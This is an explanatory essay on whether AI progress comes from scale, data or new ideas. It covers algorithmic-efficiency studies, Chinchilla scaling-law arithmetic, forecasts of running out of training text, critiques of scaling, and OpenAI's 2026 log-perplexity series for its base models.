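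The best-known evidence for steady accumulation comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how much less computing power newer models needed to reach the same prediction error. They began with a standard scaling law:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the prediction error, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. They then assumed that better methods make a model behave as if it had more parameters and more data:

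N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of improvement. In their preferred version, the computing power needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

At such a rate, efficiency would have increased about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. The computing power developers used grew about a millionfold over the same years. Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the performance improvement to scale and the rest to better methods.

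They also estimated that the switch to the transformer alone was equivalent to multiplying computing power by 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That is about a fifth of the total gain from better methods, measured on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. If that is right, the transformer was a large step, but most of the gain came from other improvements.

But that history looks smooth partly because the formula assumes that methods improve at a constant exponential rate. Ho and colleagues checked for a single change of pace by comparing the years before and after various dates. The difference was pronounced only for 2017, the year of the transformer. They did not consider this strong evidence of a speed-up, and they had too little data to rule out smaller changes.

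Anson Ho, the study's first author, has since written in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that almost all such estimates, including his own, were misleading. His model treated all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given time, and one critic calculated that correcting this might make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

His best guess is that efficiency, including gains from post-training, improves about tenfold a year. That would imply a millionfold improvement between OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. He finds this puzzling because the two designs do not look different enough to explain a gap that large.

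### A few leaps that grew with scale

One possible explanation is that a few innovations became more valuable as models grew. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without particular improvements. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing power the old method needs to match the new one.

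Most of the improvements were minor. Changes to the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the activation functions and other components each saved less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped. The total gain over an older design would be 21.7-fold if the separate gains multiplied, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold.

That older design was the LSTM, or long short-term memory network, the usual choice for language before the transformer. An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a running summary of what it has read. A transformer can compare all the pieces of a text directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers, and found that the transformer's advantage widened with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer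 to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

They then extrapolated to the computing power of notable models in 2023:

| Improvement | Estimated gain | Share of total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360× | 100% |

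The second row refers to two scaling recipes. The earlier one, published by OpenAI researchers in 2020, was to put most additional computing power into larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion.

These results support the leap account. Gundlach and colleagues describe progress as "punctuated", with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper, similarly divides AI progress into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025.

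Gundlach and colleagues also show how one leap can look like steady progress. If developers adopt a better architecture once and then only increase their computing power, their efficiency relative to the old design will rise every year, as long as the architecture's advantage grows with scale. In one of the paper's examples, the same series of models improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers. A smooth curve like the one Ho and colleagues fitted may therefore reflect a single large innovation.

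The weakness in the factor of 352 is that it assumes a trend continues over a hundred-thousandfold increase in computation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 arithmetic operations, while a typical notable model in 2023 used about 10^22. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better.

Their account is also less complete than it appears. They report a gap of 6.5 times between their figure of 3,360 times and the earlier figure of 22,000 times, but they count from 2012 and the earlier figure starts in 2014. Halving every eight months for the full eleven years would give a gain of roughly 93,000 times, so the unexplained gap is closer to 28 times. Better data and smaller innovations could account for some of it, or the original estimate may be too high.

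The figures also give a rough idea of how much longer progress would have taken without the transformer. If the factor of 352 is right, an LSTM trained with the computing power typical of 2023 would perform about as well as an early transformer trained with 1/352 as much. The computing power used to train notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, so the delay would have been around four years. The estimate of 7.2 times from Ho and colleagues implies a delay of about a year and a half.

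Without the transformer, ChatGPT might still have arrived, but a few years later. For that to happen, investors would have had to keep paying for larger models despite worse results. Training an LSTM is also hard to spread across many processors, because the model has to process each text in sequence.

### Old ideas, new data and more computing power

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the classic argument for computing power over ingenuity in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he concluded that general methods that use computing power work best in the end, by a large margin. In his account, researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but then progress stalls, and a simpler method with far more computing power eventually overtakes them.

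His examples come from several fields. Many chess researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game and were dismayed when Deep Blue won by searching through possible moves. Search and self-play succeeded in Go about 20 years later. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced features that researchers had designed by hand.

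New ideas still matter in Sutton's argument, although it is sometimes taken to mean that they don't. Search and learning are themselves ideas, and he values them because they keep improving as computing power grows. By that standard, the transformer is a good example of his lesson. His cases show only that a method has to scale well, and the LSTM experiments suggest that some methods scale better than others.

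Jack Morris, whose essay Freethink reprinted, gives the main credit to data instead. He pairs each of his four breakthroughs with a source of data that researchers had not previously used on a large scale:

| Breakthrough | New source of data |
|---|---|
| Deep neural networks | ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures |
| Transformers | Text from across the web |
| RLHF | People's judgements of good answers |
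| Reasoning models | Verifiers, such as calculators and compilers, that can check an answer |

He argues that the learning methods are older than the breakthroughs, tracing the main method of pretraining to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s and the reinforcement learning behind RLHF and reasoning models to 1992. If AlexNet or the transformer had never existed, some other design would probably have learned from the same data. He therefore expects the next breakthrough to come from a new source of data, perhaps video or robots.

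Morris's best evidence is that a group of researchers spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, which has a different architecture from a transformer, until it roughly matched a transformer trained on the same data. James Betker, an OpenAI researcher whom Willison quoted, made the stronger claim that, with enough parameters and training, nearly every model converges to the same point on a given dataset, so the data determines the model's behaviour.

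Architecture still matters, as Betker's own remark suggests. He calls everything other than the dataset a means of using computing power efficiently, but efficiency determines what a laboratory can afford to train. Two designs might produce similar results while one costs hundreds of times more to train.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the importance of data experimentally. They took a publicly known model recipe and a public collection of training text from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text. They scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At their largest computing budget, 10^19 operations, using newer data was equivalent to having 12.0 times as much computing power, and using newer recipes was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much.

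Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Multiplying the two separate gains would give about 44 times, so they overlap considerably. Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare, and that work on models may have been valuable mainly because it made larger training runs possible.

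Every recipe in the experiment, from GPT-2 onward, used a transformer. The results therefore cover only improvements made after the switch to transformers, where better data seems to have mattered more than better design. They don't show whether better data would have helped an LSTM as much.

Data and computing power explain the long waits in the table particularly well. The learning method for deep networks existed by 1986, but AlexNet also needed the ImageNet dataset and graphics processors. Yuksel and Yilmazer credit Andrew Ng and his team with showing in 2009 that these processors could train networks of more than 100 million parameters in a reasonable time, and they date ImageNet to 2010. Researchers made the breakthrough within about two years of having both, using decades-old ideas.

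Later refinements also mattered. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. He kept the network the same size but used modern training techniques, which cut its error rate by 60%, though it could still only read digits.

### How common are sudden jumps?

A breakthrough in method doesn't always produce a sudden jump in results. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, measures how often technologies jump ahead of their previous trend. If a metric had been rising by two units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it would have made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

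The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives. They called a discontinuity large if it represented at least 100 years of progress, and robust if it clearly departed from a well-established trend. Ten events met both conditions on at least one measure, and 12 of the 38 trends (32%) contained such a discontinuity. Nuclear weapons, for example, represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive.

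This is a loose upper limit on how often technologies jump, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain discontinuities. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found "big" ones in 12 of 50 technologies (24%). If only a third of those met a stricter standard, an assumption the paper uses for illustration, the share would be 8%.

Even in the trends AI Impacts chose, large and robust jumps contributed only 14% of total progress on average. Of 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the height of a building, 11 contained a large jump. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job, which is closer to what users want, contained one. Six trends is a small sample, but the difference suggests that a large jump in one feature is a poor guide to how useful a product is.

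Neither of the AI trends in the study jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at once. AlexNet's error rate was not that far ahead of the earlier trend, although that trend rested on only two years of competition results. The best chess programs on a Swedish rating list improved without a jump of that size between 1984 and 2018. The list covers programs for ordinary computers and never included Deep Blue, so it doesn't show that Deep Blue was a small advance. But it does suggest that chess became front-page news in 1997 because, after machines had been improving for years, one of them finally passed the best human player.

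Gradual improvement can cause a sudden public reaction, because people pay attention when a machine passes a threshold they care about. If ChatGPT passed such a threshold for reliability, the size of the reaction is weak evidence of how much the technology had improved in the previous year.

### What hindsight does to the list

Lists of AI breakthroughs mostly contain ideas that worked. Expert systems were a strong candidate for such a list in 1985 but rarely appear on one now. These lists make progress look more orderly than it was because they leave out ideas that seemed equally promising but led nowhere.

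The length of the lag also depends on the starting date. The table dates reasoning models from 2022, when Google researchers showed that language models solve more problems if prompts include worked steps. Morris starts from the reinforcement learning of 1992, which makes the lag 32 years instead of two. The transformer has the same problem, because researchers were already using attention, its central mechanism, for translation in 2014. Almost any invention will look like an old idea if it is described generally enough, so the claim that there are no new ideas is hard to disprove.

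The number of breakthroughs is uncertain. Morris counts four, but Yuksel and Yilmazer list nine milestones between 2009 and 2022. One is Word2Vec, a 2013 method for representing words as numbers. It succeeded largely because its simple design allowed it to be trained on far more text, so it could count as either a new idea or a better use of data.

Methods now listed as breakthroughs often gave researchers less reason to be impressed when they were new. Ho and colleagues note that older designs can be more efficient than transformers at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude more broadly that an important innovation may look modest, or even harmful, until someone tests it with enough computing power. The method behind the next major release could therefore already be published, and small experiments might not reveal its importance.

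## Why do some researchers expect scaling to fall short of another leap?

Critics of scaling doubt that the improvements from larger models will be large enough, or of the right kind, to amount to another leap. Few claim that larger models will stop improving. After his November 2025 interview, Sutskever clarified on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

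### Diminishing returns

The case for diminishing returns rests on scaling laws, the same formulas that persuaded companies to build larger models. The most influential comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, DeepMind's Chinchilla study. The team trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted the formula that Ho and colleagues also used:

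L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

As before, L is the prediction error, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text, here measured in tokens, which are short pieces of text averaging about 0.8 of an English word. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, since nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from its limited training text. A and B set the size of these two extra errors, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

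The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The team tested its findings by training Chinchilla itself, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model, the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, it gives:

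L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the second model needs a hundred times as much computing power as the first. The first model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14.4%, and the second about 16.3%. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing power used for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes more than three years.

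A laboratory could not do much better by dividing the computing power differently. If C is the computing power available, then D = C / 6N, and the formula becomes:

L = E + A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β

The error is lowest where a slightly larger N neither raises nor lowers L, which happens when:

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

At that point, making the model 1% larger would help as much as giving it 1% more text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) solves for N and shows that the best model size grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)). Because α and β are similar, N and D should both grow roughly with the square root of C. Both penalties then shrink in proportion to C^(−0.15). Each halving of the remaining gap to E therefore requires multiplying computing power by about 90.

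*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the results from a chart in DeepMind's paper and found that the paper's published constants fitted them badly. DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early, as DeepMind's team later confirmed, and rounding had added to the error. The published constants also implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected constants agree with the 20 that DeepMind had used for Chinchilla.

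| Parameters | Training tokens | Computing power | Predicted error, 2022 constants | Predicted error, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100× | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000× | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The correction makes the outlook for scaling slightly worse. Even an unlimited model would only reach an error of 1.82, about what the original constants predicted for a hundredfold increase. With either set of constants, each hundredfold increase reduces the error by at most half as much as the one before.

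The lower rows are rough guesses. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula, when fitted to smaller training runs, predicted larger ones poorly, and that its errors grew as the gap in computing power widened. The constants may also depend on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that, for the same computing budget, DeepMind's results suggest a model of 40 billion parameters on one collection of web text and 73 billion on another, though DeepMind used different methods to get the two figures.

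Sara Hooker, who formerly led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, goes further in her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She argues that the link between training compute and performance has become highly uncertain, because small recent models often beat much larger old ones. For example, a Cohere model with 8 billion parameters outperformed BLOOM, an earlier open model 22 times its size. Her examples are a good argument against relying on size alone, but they also show how much developers can gain from better data and training, and many of those gains are incremental.

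### Why a small fall in error can matter

The main reply to the argument from diminishing returns is that the loss L is an average over all tokens. Many tokens are easy to predict, such as the end of a common phrase, and others are almost impossible, such as a stranger's surname. Only a small share of tokens depend on whether a model can do arithmetic or follow an argument. A model can improve greatly on those tokens while its average loss barely changes.

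Chinchilla is an example of how a small drop in predicted error can accompany a large gain in test scores. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using about as much computing power as Chinchilla. The published formula gives Gopher an error of 1.99, only about 0.06 worse than Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

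Small gains also compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step of a 50-step task right 95% of the time will finish without a mistake in about 8% of attempts. At 99% per step, that rises to about 61%. For the user, an improvement of four percentage points per step turns a tool that nearly always fails into one that usually works.

This doesn't guarantee a leap, because the formula doesn't predict which abilities a given fall in error will bring. Genewein and colleagues, who mostly work at Google DeepMind, treat how ability depends on computing power as an open question. They also argue that raw computing power understates progress. Each year, hardware improves by about 1.5 times, spending grows by 2.5 times and methods become three times as efficient. Multiplied together, these give a roughly tenfold annual increase in what they call effective compute. At that rate, the hundredfold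 increase in the example would take two years. They attribute most of the efficiency gains to many small changes, although the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the transformer accounted for much more.

### Running out of text

The larger models in the table would also need far more text. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated how long the supply of public, human-written text would last. They updated the estimate in 2024, when the largest training datasets held around 10 trillion tokens and dataset sizes were growing about 2.4-fold a year.

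Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web pages indexed by search engines contain about 510 trillion tokens of text, with a 95% confidence interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10–40% of it is good enough to train on. But developers can train on the same text several times, which they treat as equivalent to having up to five times as much, so the two adjustments roughly cancel out. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the research, gives a usable stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

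In PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out*, Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers, called this "a serious bottleneck" because companies that run short of data can no longer scale up their models efficiently. Sutskever, who had a similar view, compared data to fossil fuel at a conference in December 2024 and predicted that pretraining as researchers knew it would end.

The date is uncertain and has already moved. The group first forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2026, but developers then learned to make better use of the text they had. Their demand for text has also grown. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter only minimizes the error for a given training budget. Many developers train smaller models on much more text than that because small models are cheaper to run.

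If developers kept to the rule, text would run short only when more of it would do little to improve models. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that training a model on the whole stock would take about 5 × 10^28 operations, roughly 85,000 times as many as Chinchilla. Under the published scaling law, such a model would close about four-fifths of the gap between Chinchilla's error and the minimum. The arguments from scarce text and from diminishing returns are therefore largely about the same limit.

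Developers also have other sources of data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and its videos to about 1,350 trillion, though nobody knows how much a model would learn about language from them. In one experiment they cite, repeating text and adding computer code made up for losing as much as 75% of the text. Genewein and colleagues expect that models could learn from data they generate themselves by acting in simulations or in the real world. In 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that a lack of data would stall scaling at 10%.

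Self-generated data works best when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. It is less clear how a model could generate its own evidence about, for example, which advice helps a grieving friend. The text limit therefore seems more likely to make progress uneven than to stop it. If the limit forces developers to replace human text with a new source of data, Morris would call that a breakthrough, while others would call it another form of scaling.

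### Abilities that language models lack

A more fundamental objection is that some abilities don't come from predicting text, however large the model. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, or AAAI (2025), published a report on the future of the field by a panel of researchers. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel found that existing systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and had no structured memory for events. It also found that they reasoned poorly about cause and effect and had limited interaction with the physical world.

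The lack of continuous learning is easy to see in everyday use. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so if a user corrects a mistake, the model can use the correction only while it remains part of the conversation. Software can save notes and show them to the model later, which works reasonably well for facts, such as a client's name, but less well for skills that an employee would pick up over months on the job.

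Language models also need far more data than people do. The organizers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Chinchilla was trained on about 1.1 trillion words, more than 10,000 times as many. In his 2025 interview, Sutskever argued that models generalize much worse than people, and he did not believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

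This inefficiency matters less to users than to scientists, because a company pays to train a model once and can then serve it to hundreds of millions of people. But a system that needs thousands of examples may never become useful where little data exists, as with a rare disease or one firm's internal procedures.

LeCun's main objection is that language models lack a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that would let them predict the results of an action. He argues that most of this knowledge never appears in text. In a 2024 interview, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about 20 megabytes a second through the optic nerve. That comes to around 10^15 bytes, about 50 times the text used to train a large language model at the time. He favours systems that learn from video and predict events in an abstract form rather than in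 every detail.

His comparison counts bytes, but most of what a child sees in one second is nearly identical to what it saw the second before. People blind from birth also develop normal intelligence with far less sensory data. AAAI's chapter on robots and other embodied systems emphasizes action instead. In this view, a system needs to try things and see what happens in order to learn how to act, and passively watching the world, even on video, is not enough. But the chapter also notes that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about cause and effect.

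LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to be unreliable because they write one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is:

P = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 0.1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct only about 37% of the time. That figure holds only if mistakes are independent and the model cannot recover from them. Reasoning models often notice and correct their mistakes, so this assumption is too pessimistic. Even if it were right, halving the error rate would let a model write answers twice as long with the same reliability. Small improvements are valuable in a 50-step task for the same reason.

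The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs new architectures, preferably ones that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, he pointed to apparent support from Altman, an old opponent. Altman had said in 2026 that he would bet that there was another architecture to find, one "as big of a gain as transformers" had been over LSTMs. Marcus contrasted this with Altman's claim, fourteen months earlier, that OpenAI knew how to build human-level AI.

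Marcus's headline goes further than the Altman remark he quotes. Altman was betting that a better architecture exists, and he suggested using AI to look for it. That doesn't imply that progress depends on finding one. Still, if Altman is right, the gain could be very large, as it was with the transformer.

### Orion, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

From late 2024, critics could cite the performance of actual models as well as theoretical limits. That November, The Information reported that Orion, the large model OpenAI was preparing to succeed GPT-4, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees did not find it reliably better at coding. Bloomberg reported similar problems at Google and Anthropic a few days later, and Altman responded on X that "there is no wall".

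OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. Altman called it a giant, expensive model and warned that it would not set records on standard tests. It cost developers 15 to 30 times as much as OpenAI's usual model, GPT-4o. Within two months, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API.

GPT-4.5 could have been a disappointing product even if scaling was working as well as before, though many critics concluded that making models larger had stopped working. The scaling law predicts a smaller improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said on the day GPT-4.5 launched that each half-step in the version number represented roughly ten times as much pretraining compute. By his rule, the move from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was a hundredfold increase, which would halve the gap to the lowest possible error. The move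 to GPT-4.5 was a tenfold increase, which would reduce the remaining gap by only about 30%.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Two weeks later, Cal Newport wrote in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that many people had hoped for a leap like GPT-3 or GPT-4, but that GPT-5 "seemed to be just fine". It was slightly better than earlier models for some purposes and worse for others. More than 4,000 ChatGPT users signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o. Marcus, who had predicted this outcome for years, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming".

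Newport, a computer scientist and writer, attributed the result to the end of a period in which pretraining had brought broad gains. After GPT-4, companies kept enlarging their models but gained less from it. They then turned to post-training, which he compared to tuning a car they had already built. He said this improved scores on particular tests without making the models much more capable in general. Marcus told Newport that he rarely heard companies describe the models of 2025 as much more useful than those of 2024.

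Newport was right that companies had changed their priorities, but GPT-5 is weak evidence that scaling had failed. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, so its reception can't show what a larger model would have done. GPT-5 also came only four months after o3, a strong reasoning model, so the improvement looked small to people who followed every release.

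The broader prediction of a plateau has not held up well, since models released over the following year did much longer and harder tasks. Genewein and colleagues mention one project in which AI helped translate a program of about 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks.

### What the AAAI survey measured

The most cited evidence that experts doubt scaling is a survey in the AAAI's *Report on the future of AI research* (Smith, 2025), which 24 experienced researchers worked on between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The report invited the wider community to say how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Of those who answered, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

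The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and roughly 20% were students. Just over half were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Only 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI. The 76% figure may therefore come from far fewer than 475 people, although press reports usually apply it to the whole sample.

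Academics may be more sceptical of scaling than researchers at the companies that do most of it, either because they have less at stake or because they have seen less of the latest work. The respondents also seem to have favoured older approaches to AI. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning. Few leading language models are built that way, so people with this view had reason to doubt the current approach.

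The question's wording is also open to interpretation. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* describes the question as being about adding computing power and data to current models. But "current AI approaches" could also include reinforcement learning, tools and reasoning models, which were new when the panel began its work. Someone who expected a larger chatbot to fall short might have answered differently about a system that combined these.

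### Human-level AI is a different target

The survey and most of the critics' statements concern AGI, which is a much higher bar than matching ChatGPT's public impact. In March 2022, Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Less than nine months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could not learn from experience, planned poorly and regularly invented facts. Its success shows that a system can have nearly all the weaknesses Marcus described and still change what the public thinks of AI, though it doesn't refute his claim that scaling will not lead to AGI.

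The argument from missing abilities is therefore much weaker, except on reliability. People can tolerate mistakes in a draft they will read anyway, but they are unlikely to let software file their taxes unless it almost never fails. If the next ChatGPT moment depends on people handing over such work, and current methods can't make models reliable enough, it will need a new method. Continuous learning could also matter, because an assistant that steadily improved at its user's job would be a new experience even for people who have used chatbots for years.

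Diminishing returns may be a greater problem for public impact than for AGI. A government or a large company might pay a lot to run a system that could do the work of a leading scientist, but ChatGPT spread because anyone could use it for free. A model with ten times as many parameters costs roughly ten times as much per word to run, which is partly why GPT-4.5 was so expensive. But this expense delays wide use more than it prevents it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given task falls at least fourfold a year, so a tenfold difference would disappear in less than two years.

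The shortage of text matters less for a release with ChatGPT's public impact. InstructGPT needed only tens of thousands of prompts, and a company could make a similar improvement to an existing model even if no new web text were left to train on.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are more relevant to public impact than to AGI, because much of the criticism was about how little they changed for users. Although OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users and enormous publicity, neither model caused anything like the reaction to ChatGPT in 2022. But both were released in a chat interface that people already knew, so we can't tell from them how the public would have reacted to a similar improvement in a new kind of product.

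## What has improved the models since 2022, scale or new ideas?

Until late 2026, outsiders had only test scores and rumours to judge how OpenAI's models were improving. On 22 November 2026, the company published the prediction errors of its base models, going back to the one behind the original ChatGPT. A base model is the product of pretraining, before post-training turns it into an assistant or a reasoner, so the figures help separate the gains made in pretraining from those made afterwards.

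### OpenAI's log-perplexity series

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports the log-perplexity of each base model, where lower scores are better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says OpenAI tests the models on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of their training data. OpenAI had already used this kind of test for GPT-4.5. Weights & Biases, which sells tools for training models, explains that public test questions often appear in large models' training data, so a better score on them may only reflect better memorization.

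| Base model | Released | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Close to GPT-4 |
| GPT-6.2 | Late 2026 | About 0.76 |
| Internal OpenAI model | Unreleased | About 0.73 |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the values for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in a reply reported in IT之家's Chinese news article *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

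OpenAI treats log-perplexity as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, which machine-learning software normally computes with natural logarithms. On that basis, perplexity is e^0.99 ≈ 2.69 for GPT-3.5 and e^0.76 ≈ 2.14 for GPT-6.2. GPT-3.5 was roughly as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 2.69 equally likely tokens, and GPT-6.2 among 2.14. With base-2 logarithms, the perplexities would be 1.99 and 1.69. None of these scores is comparable with the 1.94 that the scaling law gives for Chinchilla, because code is more predictable than ordinary prose.

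Log-perplexity fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. It then hardly changed for almost three years, apart from GPT-4.5. It fell by roughly 0.14 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, in less than a year, nearly twice the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the series. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the fall during 2026 would have taken about six years.

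The ratio makes the change look more abrupt than it was. The earlier rate averages one sharp drop and a long flat stretch, and GPT-4.5's log-perplexity was well below the level of that flat stretch. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so OpenAI had reached that level a year earlier with a model it soon withdrew from its API. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2, log-perplexity fell by about 0.12 in a year and three-quarters, around three times the earlier rate.

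### How reliable is the series?

OpenAI concedes that it has only a small amount of held-out data. Testing every model on the same text reduces the effect of chance on comparisons, but a few unusual files could still distort the measured size of a change. The test also consists entirely of one company's code, so if OpenAI added more or better code to its training data in 2026, the score would improve by more than the model's ability in other subjects.

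OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and the series may not correct for the switch. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so cutting the same text into fewer, longer tokens makes the score worse even if the model is equally good. For example, a total error of 900 averages 0.90 over 1,000 tokens but 0.98 over 920 longer ones. The switch could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the models may have improved more during the flat years than the series shows. It would not explain the fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

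The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

Microsoft provided the best outside check so far by running its own base model, MAI-2 Base, on the same test with OpenAI's permission. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, reported a result of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026. The two numbers are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI. A second company reaching this level makes it less likely that the fall is only an artefact. However, Microsoft is not a fully independent competitor, because it has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026).

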